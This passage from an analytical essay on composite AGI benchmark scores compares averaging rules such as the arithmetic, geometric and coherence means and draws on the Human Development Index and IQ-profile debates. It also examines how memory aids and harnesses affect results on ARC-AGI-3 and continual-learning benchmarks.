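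Adding the fourth test lowers Model E's average from 87 to 65. Every other model's average also falls by a quarter, so the ranking stays the same. Someone who looked only at the correlations and the ranking could not tell that all five models lacked an ability.

The published factor analyses have the same limitation, because none of their benchmarks tests whether a model can learn something in one session and recall it in a later one. If Haznitrama and colleagues had added such a test and all 156 models had scored zero, their general factor would still have accounted for 75% of the differences on the other ten benchmarks. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Federiakin points out that even a very large set of questions can systematically leave out an important part of an ability.

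Nobody can yet run a useful factor analysis on the AGI score itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues published results for only two models. With two models, any two abilities must correlate at exactly 1 or −1, unless the models tie on either ability, which leaves the correlation undefined. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tie on long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed. The other seven abilities correlate perfectly, which shows only that GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on all of them.

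A weak factor doesn't show that models lack general ability either, since a hundred models that all matched an educated adult equally well would produce no factor at all. The factor can even weaken as a model improves. Suppose model C gains a working long-term memory, and its score on the memory test rises from 0 to 100. The memory scores now vary, but they don't correlate with the other three tests, because model C is exactly average on those. The first component of the four-test battery now accounts for only 68% of the differences, down from 91%, although no model has become worse at anything. A fall like the one Krakauer reports could therefore mean that some models are gaining abilities that the others still lack.

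## How the averaging rule treats a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points for the ten abilities, which gives the same result as averaging ten percentages. They say the total is convenient but could mislead, because it can hide the failure of an ability that others depend on. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage.

They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. A plain average doesn't reflect that limit. If one of an engine's ten essential parts fails completely, the engine stops, but the average condition of its parts falls by only a tenth. Other kinds of average behave more like the engine.

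### From the plain average to the weakest ability

The plain average, or arithmetic mean, belongs to a family called power means. To calculate one, an evaluator writes each of the n scores as a number s between 0 and 1, raises it to a power p, averages the results and then reverses the power:

power mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for all the scores. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the weakest abilities.

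A compensatory rule lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. To see how compensatory each mean is, suppose a system scores 50% on two abilities and then falls to 25% on one of them. The table shows what it would need on the other to keep its overall score at 50%:

| Rule | p | Score needed on the other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 75% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 100% |
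| Harmonic mean | −1 | No score is high enough |
| Minimum | −∞ | No score is high enough |

The minimum is stricter than the harmonic mean, because nothing could make up for even a fall from 50% to 49%.

The appropriate rule depends on how a job uses the abilities. If a job consists of ten tasks that each need a different ability, a system missing one ability can still do nine of them, and the arithmetic mean describes it well. But if every task needs all ten abilities, each score is the chance that the ability works when needed, and failures are independent, then the chance of completing a task is the product of the ten scores. A system that scores 90% on every ability would complete about 35% of its tasks, and one that scores 0% on any ability would complete none. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product, so it ranks systems in the same order as their success rates.

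Most real jobs are somewhere in between. A system without long-term memory storage can answer a single legal question as well as any other system, but it would struggle to run a lawsuit for six months.

### Two profiles under every rule

The next table applies the rules to the system missing only one ability and to GPT-5's October 2025 profile (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30%).

| Rule | p | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-5 |
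|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 90% | 57% |
| Power mean halfway to the geometric | 0.5 | 81% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0% | 0% |

(The harmonic mean of a list with a zero in it involves dividing by zero. Its value approaches 0% as the lowest score does.)

The arithmetic mean hides the missing ability. The last three rules give both systems the same score as a system that can do nothing, which hides the abilities they do have. If GPT-5's successor scored twice as high on visual processing as GPT-5 and stopped hallucinating, its geometric mean would still be zero unless it also gained some long-term memory storage.

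### Averaging the averages

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a compromise that averages the power means for every value of p from −1 to 1, a range that includes the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means. Fourati says this measures coherence, meaning adequate ability in every area with no catastrophic failure in any. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

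Fourati argues for a stricter rule because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. Fourati cites the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. But a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that losing one would disable the other. H.M. could no longer form new memories after his operation, yet his IQ was no lower than before. He did lose the capacity to do anything that required both memory and intelligence, including most jobs. H.M.'s case supports a strict rule for predicting how someone will manage in everyday life, but not for describing how many abilities they still have.

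To avoid a geometric mean of zero, Fourati replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor. The floor is 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a ten-thousandth of one percent. Fourati says this is small enough to leave the other scores unaffected, which is true, but the choice has a large effect on the result. Here are the scores with that floor and with a floor of 0.01, or 1%:

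| System | Rule | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | Geometric mean | 25% | 63% |
| | Harmonic mean | About 0% | 9% |
| | Coherence | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | Geometric mean | 15% | 39% |
| | Harmonic mean | About 0% | 9% |
| | Coherence | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Geometric mean | About 0% | 9% |
| | Coherence | 7% | 12% |

GPT-5's coherence is 23% here instead of 24% because Fourati used the early version of its profile, which added up to 58%.

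The test results give no reason to prefer one floor to the other. The AGI score awards whole points, so each ability moves in steps of 10%, and the battery can't distinguish a true memory score of 1% from one of 0.0001%. Yet GPT-5 scores less than a quarter of full marks with the lower floor and more than a third with the higher one. The choice of floor affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5 scores about three times as high as GPT-4 with either.

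Unlike the geometric mean, the coherence score does not need a floor. An evaluator could count the power mean as zero for every p from −1 to 0 and calculate the rest as usual. GPT-5 would then get about 22%, and the system with nine perfect abilities about 36%. The drawback is that half of the range of p would add nothing to the score of any system that scores zero on an ability.

### What one point can do

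Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. With the final profile and Fourati's floor, coherence would rise from 23% to 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points. Fourati takes this jump as a sign that the measure works, because removing the worst bottleneck should matter more than other improvements. If GPT-5 instead gained 30 percentage points in speed, its coherence would rise only to 25%.

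Most of the jump comes from the first point, however:

| GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 23% |
| 10% | 58% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

A system can earn that first point by remembering the gist of a short story, which is tested without a numerical pass mark. One grader's opinion of one plot summary could therefore double GPT-5's coherence score, even though a system that could remember stories but not names, preferences or procedures would still have a severe memory problem.

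Leaving out the test of long-term memory storage would have an even larger effect. GPT-5's arithmetic mean would then be 63% and its coherence 58%. A strict averaging rule can show a missing ability only if the battery tests for it, and the rule makes the total more sensitive to which abilities are tested.

The score also depends on where an evaluator applies the rule. Fourati shows that also using a geometric mean within each ability would cut GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%, mainly because it failed the card-sorting test, which is worth one point. Its scores for visual processing, auditory processing and speed would fall almost to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general ability. But by the same reasoning, a person who can't judge which of two musical notes is higher would have almost no auditory processing ability, however well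 they understood speech.

### Checking the measure against other tests

Fourati cites two benchmarks as evidence that coherence is closer to real general ability than the arithmetic mean is. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, nearer to the model's coherence of 24% than to its average of 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its coherence of 7%.

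One model on each benchmark is too little to establish a pattern. There is also no reason for a percentage on a set of puzzles to equal a percentage on a battery of ten abilities, since easier puzzles would raise only the first. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5's coherence would be 36%, and the match with ARC-AGI-2 would look much weaker.

Later results make the match look like a coincidence. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by April 2026. With Fourati's floor, a system that scores zero in any of the ten abilities can't have a coherence above 38%. GPT-5.5's coherence could match its puzzle score only if the model had also gained long-term memory storage and become strong in almost everything else, neither of which is required to solve visual puzzles.

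Fourati also applied the measure to 17 public benchmarks, using results that Google DeepMind had published for four models. Fourati reports a coherence of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 40% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42% | 40% |
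| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 36% | 33% |

No model scored zero on any of these benchmarks, so the floor has no effect. The measure still separates Gemini 3 Pro, which had no very low scores, from the other three. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.1, largely because Claude scored 36% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on one benchmark that involves finding items on a computer screen. The arithmetic mean conceals that gap, which would matter to an office that wants a model to operate its software.

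But a low score can also mean that a benchmark is hard. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of especially difficult contest problems, but it plainly doesn't lack mathematical ability, since it scored 94% on AIME 2025, another mathematics contest. A rule that emphasises a model's lowest scores will tend to emphasise the hardest benchmarks, where tiny differences in score have large effects on the average. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.6% on MathArena Apex, as Claude did, instead of 0.5%, its harmonic mean over all 17 benchmarks would have risen from 7% to 15%.

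Gemini 3 Pro's 67% can't be compared with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests long-term memory storage. Fourati accepts that no such percentage can represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17 benchmarks, well below its 67%.

### Subtracting a penalty instead

Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, describes another way to lower the score of an uneven system. The evaluator takes the average and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are around their average. This method needs no floor, because a zero can be used in the calculation like any other score.

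Chojecki's full formula also includes the cost of running the system and gives extra weight to scores near a pass mark. Without those parts, and with the penalty equal to the variance, the system with nine perfect abilities would get 81%, GPT-5 47% and GPT-4 20%.

The size of the penalty is as arbitrary as the floor. A large penalty can also lower a system's score when one of its abilities improves, which can't happen with any of the power means. If the evaluator subtracted twice the variance, GPT-5 would get 37.4%. Raising its general knowledge from 90% to 100% would then lower its score to 36.9%, because the improvement would make its profile more uneven.

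### The Human Development Index

Economists have had a similar dispute about the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries. The index combines scores for life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of these scores. The UNDP then changed to the geometric mean, because critics had objected that the old rule let high income fully offset a country's poor health.

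Switching the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean made little difference for most countries. The worked example in the UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* is China, with 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.663, and the arithmetic mean would be 0.673.

Zimbabwe shows what can happen when one score is close to zero. Its average income was $176 a year, just above the $163 that the UNDP had set as the zero point of the income scale, so its income score was about 0.01. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated how much Zimbabwe would have to improve to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Raising average income to $240 would be enough by itself. Catching up through health alone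 would require raising life expectancy from 47 to 154 years, and doing it through schooling alone would require 41 years of schooling per person.

A geometric mean depends heavily on where each scale begins. According to the UN's note, the lower limits affect comparisons between countries but the upper limits do not, because raising an upper limit shrinks every country's score by the same proportion. Zimbabwe's near-zero income score reflected both its poverty and the UNDP's choice of $163 as the lower limit for income.

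The AGI score also has zero points of this kind, such as the 50th percentile for induction. On a scale that began lower, GPT-4 might have scored 10% or 20% for on-the-spot reasoning instead of 0%. That would have added only a point or two to its arithmetic mean, but it would have greatly raised an average that emphasises the lowest scores.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, argues for going back to the arithmetic mean. The UNDP had said that the geometric mean would stop changes in any area from going unnoticed. Anand's counterexample is a country that scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If its health score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero.

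Anand also objects to replacing zeros. The UNDP's Gender Inequality Index, introduced in the same year, uses geometric means too. For countries with no women in parliament, the UNDP entered a share of 0.1%, and Anand asks why it didn't choose 0.01% or 0.001%. Under the published formula, 0.01% would have lowered the women's part of the index for those countries by about a third. Anand thinks researchers should replace an index that breaks down on valid data rather than change the data.

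Some of Anand's argument is moral and doesn't carry over to AI. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds less to the index in a poor country than in a rich one with the same life expectancy, which Anand considers unacceptable. Francisco Rodríguez of the UNDP had already answered earlier critics of the index's trade-offs in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities and that its weights don't measure what a society values. In AI testing, nobody has a comparable moral reason to insist that 10 points of speed always count as much as 10 points of memory.

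Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) criticizes the new rule but proposes an alternative to it rather than a return to the old one. The alternative would still limit how far a strength in one area could offset a weakness in another. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. The UNDP has kept the geometric mean, which appears in its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025).

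### People with uneven IQ profiles

Psychologists disagree about how to treat a full-scale IQ when its index scores are far apart. Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman, in their guides to the Wechsler test for children, advised clinicians not to interpret the full-scale score if the highest and lowest indexes differed by 23 points or more, about one and a half standard deviations. By that standard, the 70-year-old woman in Pearson's sample report, whose indexes differed by up to 27 points, should not receive a single IQ.

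The opposing argument is that a total score can still predict school results. Watkins, Glutting and Lei reported in 2007 that full-scale IQ predicted children's reading and mathematics results about as well when their index scores varied widely as when they didn't. A psychologist may therefore still find the total useful for that purpose, even if it describes the child poorly.

Neither position transfers easily to AI. The woman's weakest index was close to the average for her age, so she had every ability the test measures, while GPT-5's scores range from 0% to 100%. The evidence about prediction comes from children in ordinary schools, where a total can predict well because most schoolwork depends on the same abilities. To defend the AGI score in the same way, researchers would have to show that it predicts the performance of uneven AI systems at real jobs better than the lowest score or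 the coherence measure does.

### The case for a plain average, and for none

The strongest practical argument for the arithmetic mean is that it rises when any ability improves. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models improved in seven of the ten abilities but gained no long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean rose by 30 points, while the minimum stayed at zero.

It also limits the damage from a bad measurement. If a grader misjudges one ability by 10 percentage points, the total is wrong by only 1 point, whichever ability it is. This matters because the battery leaves so much to the grader's judgement. Anand adds, of the HDI, that an arithmetic mean can be split into the contribution of each part. For example, GPT-5's missing 43 points include 10 for long-term memory storage and 7 for speed. A geometric mean can't be broken down this way.

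These advantages make the arithmetic mean a reasonable way to track progress from one model to the next, but it is still not a good measure of whether a system can do work that needs every ability at once.

Evaluators could instead publish only the profile. They would not need to choose a value of p, a floor or a penalty, and a reader who wanted a system for a particular job could look at the abilities the job requires. Anand recalls that the economist Amartya Sen, who helped create the HDI, warned in the 2010 report against trying to "cram more and more considerations into one number". Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the coherence score.

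A profile still involves some averaging, because each of its ten entries is a sum. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for recognising speech with zeros for phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement. Journalists and investors would probably also add up the ten numbers themselves. If evaluators publish a total, they could print the lowest ability score next to it. GPT-5 would then get "57%, lowest ability 0%", and the system with nine perfect abilities would get "90%, lowest ability 0%". This would show readers that an ability is missing without requiring a floor.

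## When memory aids and tools stand in for a missing ability

GPT-5 scored 0% for long-term memory storage, but a developer could connect it to a file of notes and get an assistant that remembers a user's preferences from week to week. Whether that score still applies to the assistant depends on whether the evaluator counts the notes as part of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a developer uses a system's strength in one ability to make up for its weakness in another. The result can look like general ability until the workaround breaks down. They describe two examples, one for storing memories and one for retrieving them.

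### A long context in place of memory

A language model can read anything in its context window, so a developer who wants it to remember a project can put the whole project there. Programmers do this with entire codebases. The model can then follow a decision from last month as if it had learned it, but it loses the decision when the text is removed.

The total amount of reading grows faster than the file. Suppose a legal assistant adds 10,000 words of emails and notes to a case file each day and rereads the whole file every morning. After 30 days the file has 300,000 words, but the assistant has read 4.65 million. After 60 days the file is twice as long, and the assistant has read 18.3 million words, about four times as many.

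Hendrycks and colleagues add that so much text can overload a model's attention, and expect the method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The legal assistant might overlook details as the file grew, then lose whole documents once the file no longer fit in the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might instead be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

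### Search in place of recall

Models also make false statements about subjects their training covered. Developers often deal with this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on those passages rather than on what it learned in training.

Each search takes time, and the answer depends on what the search finds. One sample item in the AGI score is a question about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. A model with reliable recall would point this out, but a search might return pages about Napoleon's real campaigns, and the model would still have to detect the false premise. Search also doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong and therefore doesn't look anything up.

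Hendrycks and colleagues think search hides two weaknesses in a model, which can't reliably use what it learned in training and has no memory of its own experiences to update. A developer can make private documents searchable, but someone or something still has to write down what happened.

### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark of simple computer games has produced the clearest measurement of how much a memory aid can change a score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

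The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words or numbers. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a player who keeps forgetting will struggle. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

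The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that completed the first four levels with twice the baseline actions would get 10/15 × 25%, or about 17%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus on that level, but no game's score can exceed 100%.

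To set the baseline, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. That is why ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

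### How two settings changed the score

ARC Prize at first gave every model the same minimal harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness made the company's models forget.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could look back at no more than 42 screens.

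OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from earlier moves and using compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it ran this test itself on public games. In September 2026, however, ARC Prize tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on its private games under both conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

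| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
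| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Changing the effort setting shifted its score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, though scores with the adapter were close to 100% and had little room to vary. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

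Oddly, Astra's score with the Standard harness was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance could also have contributed, since ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run for each setting.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long a model reasons before each one. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

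Comparisons between models can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

Under both conditions, the memory aid has to last for only one game, so in the AGI score's terms it helps with working memory. None of this shows that Astra has long-term memory storage.

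### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including any tools and modules built into it. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. Testing the model alone would also reveal little about how the product performs. They add that the human brain, too, is made up of specialised parts that work together.

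Burnell and colleagues would also judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because of how human brains work, and an AI system may not have the same division. Burnell and colleagues would therefore measure how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately. A file of notes would count as memory if the system could use it to keep information.

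Burnell and colleagues admit that this approach has awkward consequences. A model's apparent intelligence would depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can look up historical events online, a history test measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. They want evaluators to deal with such problems test by test.

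Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake a workaround for an ability will misjudge how close AGI is. They ban external tools, such as internet search, from their memory tests, but they don't specify whether notes built into a product count as external.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize publishes results from both harnesses, labels them clearly and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions and tests whether a model can select what to write down on its own. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

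When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for official scores, because researchers could build their own knowledge of the games into the software. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that a team at Duke University built. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness used a strategy that suited some games but not others.

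That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's own reasoning and contains nothing specific to the games. It arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were trying to do from one move to the next. A person who had to forget everything except a short note after each move would probably also play worse.

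A buyer choosing an assistant has good reason to test the whole system, including any notes it keeps, because that is what the buyer will use. But a good result with notes supports only a prediction about similar conditions. A buyer who wants to know whether the assistant could run a lawsuit for six months needs evidence that its notes would still work after that long.

### Five ways to tell a substitute from the ability

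If H.M. had kept a diary after his operation, he could have looked up what he had done the week before, and someone who saw only his answers might have thought his memory was normal. But the diary would have taken longer to search every year, and he wouldn't have looked for something he didn't know he had written down. An evaluator could test for similar weaknesses to find out whether a machine's memory aid can replace long-term memory storage.

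The AGI score's memory tests already include a delay. Time alone has no effect on a file, so the delay should be measured by how much other material the system handles before the question. An evaluator could teach a system an invented cipher, give it unrelated work, and then ask it to encrypt a message. Repeating the test with enough work to fill half the context window, then two and ten times the window, would show whether the system was relying on the window. A system that wasn't would still be able to use the cipher after the longest delay.

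Interference is a problem when old and new information are similar. The evaluator might give the system the delivery terms of 20 suppliers with similar names, change the terms for 10 of them a week later, and then ask about all 20. A search for one supplier's terms could return both the old and new versions, since both match the question. Errors on the suppliers whose terms changed would show that the system had trouble updating stored information, and errors on the rest would show that it had mixed up suppliers or lost their terms. People make these errors too, so the evaluator would need human results for comparison.

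Testing a system with more material can expose a limit that a short test would miss. Some memory software retrieves a fixed number of notes at a time. If it retrieves 10, a system could list every time a client changed a deadline if there were 8 changes, but might miss some if there were 15. An evaluator could test the system with 10 facts, then 100, then 1,000, and include questions that require combining many of them.

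A fair test of memory should also check whether the system uses what it knows without a reminder. In one item that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a user mentions a new weight and a week later asks for a body mass index calculation. A search can find the weight fairly easily because the request is obviously connected to it. The search would be harder if the user had mentioned a colleague's nut allergy in March and asked for a team lunch menu in April. The evaluator could run the test again with a hint, such as "check what you know about the guests". If the system avoided nuts only with the hint, that would show it had stored the fact but couldn't be relied on to use it.

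The evaluator could track the time and money needed for one standard task, such as drafting a monthly report for the same client, after 1, 10 and 100 earlier sessions. A person usually gets faster with experience, while a system that rereads its entire history gets slower and more expensive, even if its reports are just as good.

Three kinds of memory would be likely to produce different results:

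| What the evaluator changes | Long context window | Searchable notes | Updated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work before the question | Fails once the window is full | Little effect | May gradually lose old material |
| Similar or outdated facts | Can compare versions while both fit | May retrieve the wrong version | May blend the two |
| Amount to remember | Limited by the window | Limited by what each search returns | Limit hard to predict |
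| Whether there is a reminder | Often needs none | Needs a reason to search | Should need none |
| Number of past sessions | Cost rises steadily | Cost rises slowly | Cost should stay level |

Updating a model's parameters isn't certain to work better than giving it notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts a 1989 finding that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. A system with good notes might therefore pass all five tests while one that learned by changing its parameters failed some. If so, it would be hard to justify giving the system with notes a zero just because of how its memory works. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest a separate memory module, which implies that they don't object to every addition to a model.

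### Memory in the systems of 2026

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind, the simplest of which measure recall. LongMemEval tests whether a system can answer questions about facts hidden in a long record of earlier chat sessions. Some of the facts change over the sessions, and some questions have no answer in the record. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published scores of memory systems at 68% to 85%. Those systems carry information from one session to another, but they can work out what to look for from the question.

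Other benchmarks test whether a system gets better at its work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including one in which the system forecasts world events as the news comes out and another in which it fixes a series of problems in the same codebase. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, took the most care to separate learning from existing skill. They ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time, and calculated the gain:

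gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

In one of the researchers' six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned is no longer correct.

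The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4% on average across the six tasks. The researchers also tried several kinds of memory with the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
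| Codex, an agent that summarises older conversation | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a "playbook" after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of most of the systems they tested, but Mem0 did just as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. The margins of error for the top two rows are 9 and 6 points, so small differences mean little.

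These results don't contradict the prediction that long contexts will fail over weeks, because each run had only tens of problems and the researchers acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer. The runs did show interference. Early mistakes often persisted even after corrective feedback, and stored memories sometimes made performance worse. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing from older experience on the first problem after a change, and improved only as it saw more problems of the new kind.

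*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary office work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments for someone in a particular job, and later assignments depend on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant has to list the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, then use that list to diagnose a faulty counter, repair the design, check its security and write a notice to customers. The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, which kept their notes and skills from one task to the next. With feedback and a second try after each failure, the best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 286 of the 600 assignments, including all five in 28 tasks.

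Those failures may have causes other than poor memory. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the system must meet every one. If it had a 97% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would complete about 44% of assignments even with a perfect memory. A failed assignment also ends the task, so the system gets no credit for later ones. The results show that these systems are far from reliable at long sequences of work, but not how much of the problem is due to memory.

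### Whether the zero would still stand

*Continual Learning Exam* describes learning as a change in one or both of two things, the model's parameters (θ) and the information its harness keeps (s). Experience (e) updates them:

(θ, s) + e → (θ′, s′)

In all 17 combinations, the model's parameters stayed fixed and only the information in the harness changed. If an evaluator counts only what the model itself has learned, none of the combinations has long-term memory storage. On a strict reading of the rule against external tools, they would score zero, as GPT-5 did in 2025.

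If the evaluator counts the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the score of zero no longer applies. Up to 6 of the 10 points require only text, covering a user's preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short passages and lists of words, and a system with working notes should be able to earn some of them. The other 4 are for films, visual designs and links between pictures, sounds and text, which are harder to capture in written notes. Nobody appears to have run these items on a 2026 system with its memory switched on, so the true figure could be lower than 6. Scores of 68% to 85% on LongMemEval suggest that recall is still unreliable, and the AGI score requires 90% accuracy for lists.

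Evaluators could follow ARC Prize and publish both results. If GPT-5 earned all 6 points with a good set of notes, its entry would read "57% for the model alone, 63% with notes", and readers would know that those 6 points depended on software that a developer could remove.

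## What saturation does to a composite score

A test is saturated when the leading systems all score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes them. *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. As the tests in a composite score saturate, the score stops measuring the same thing, even if its formula stays the same.

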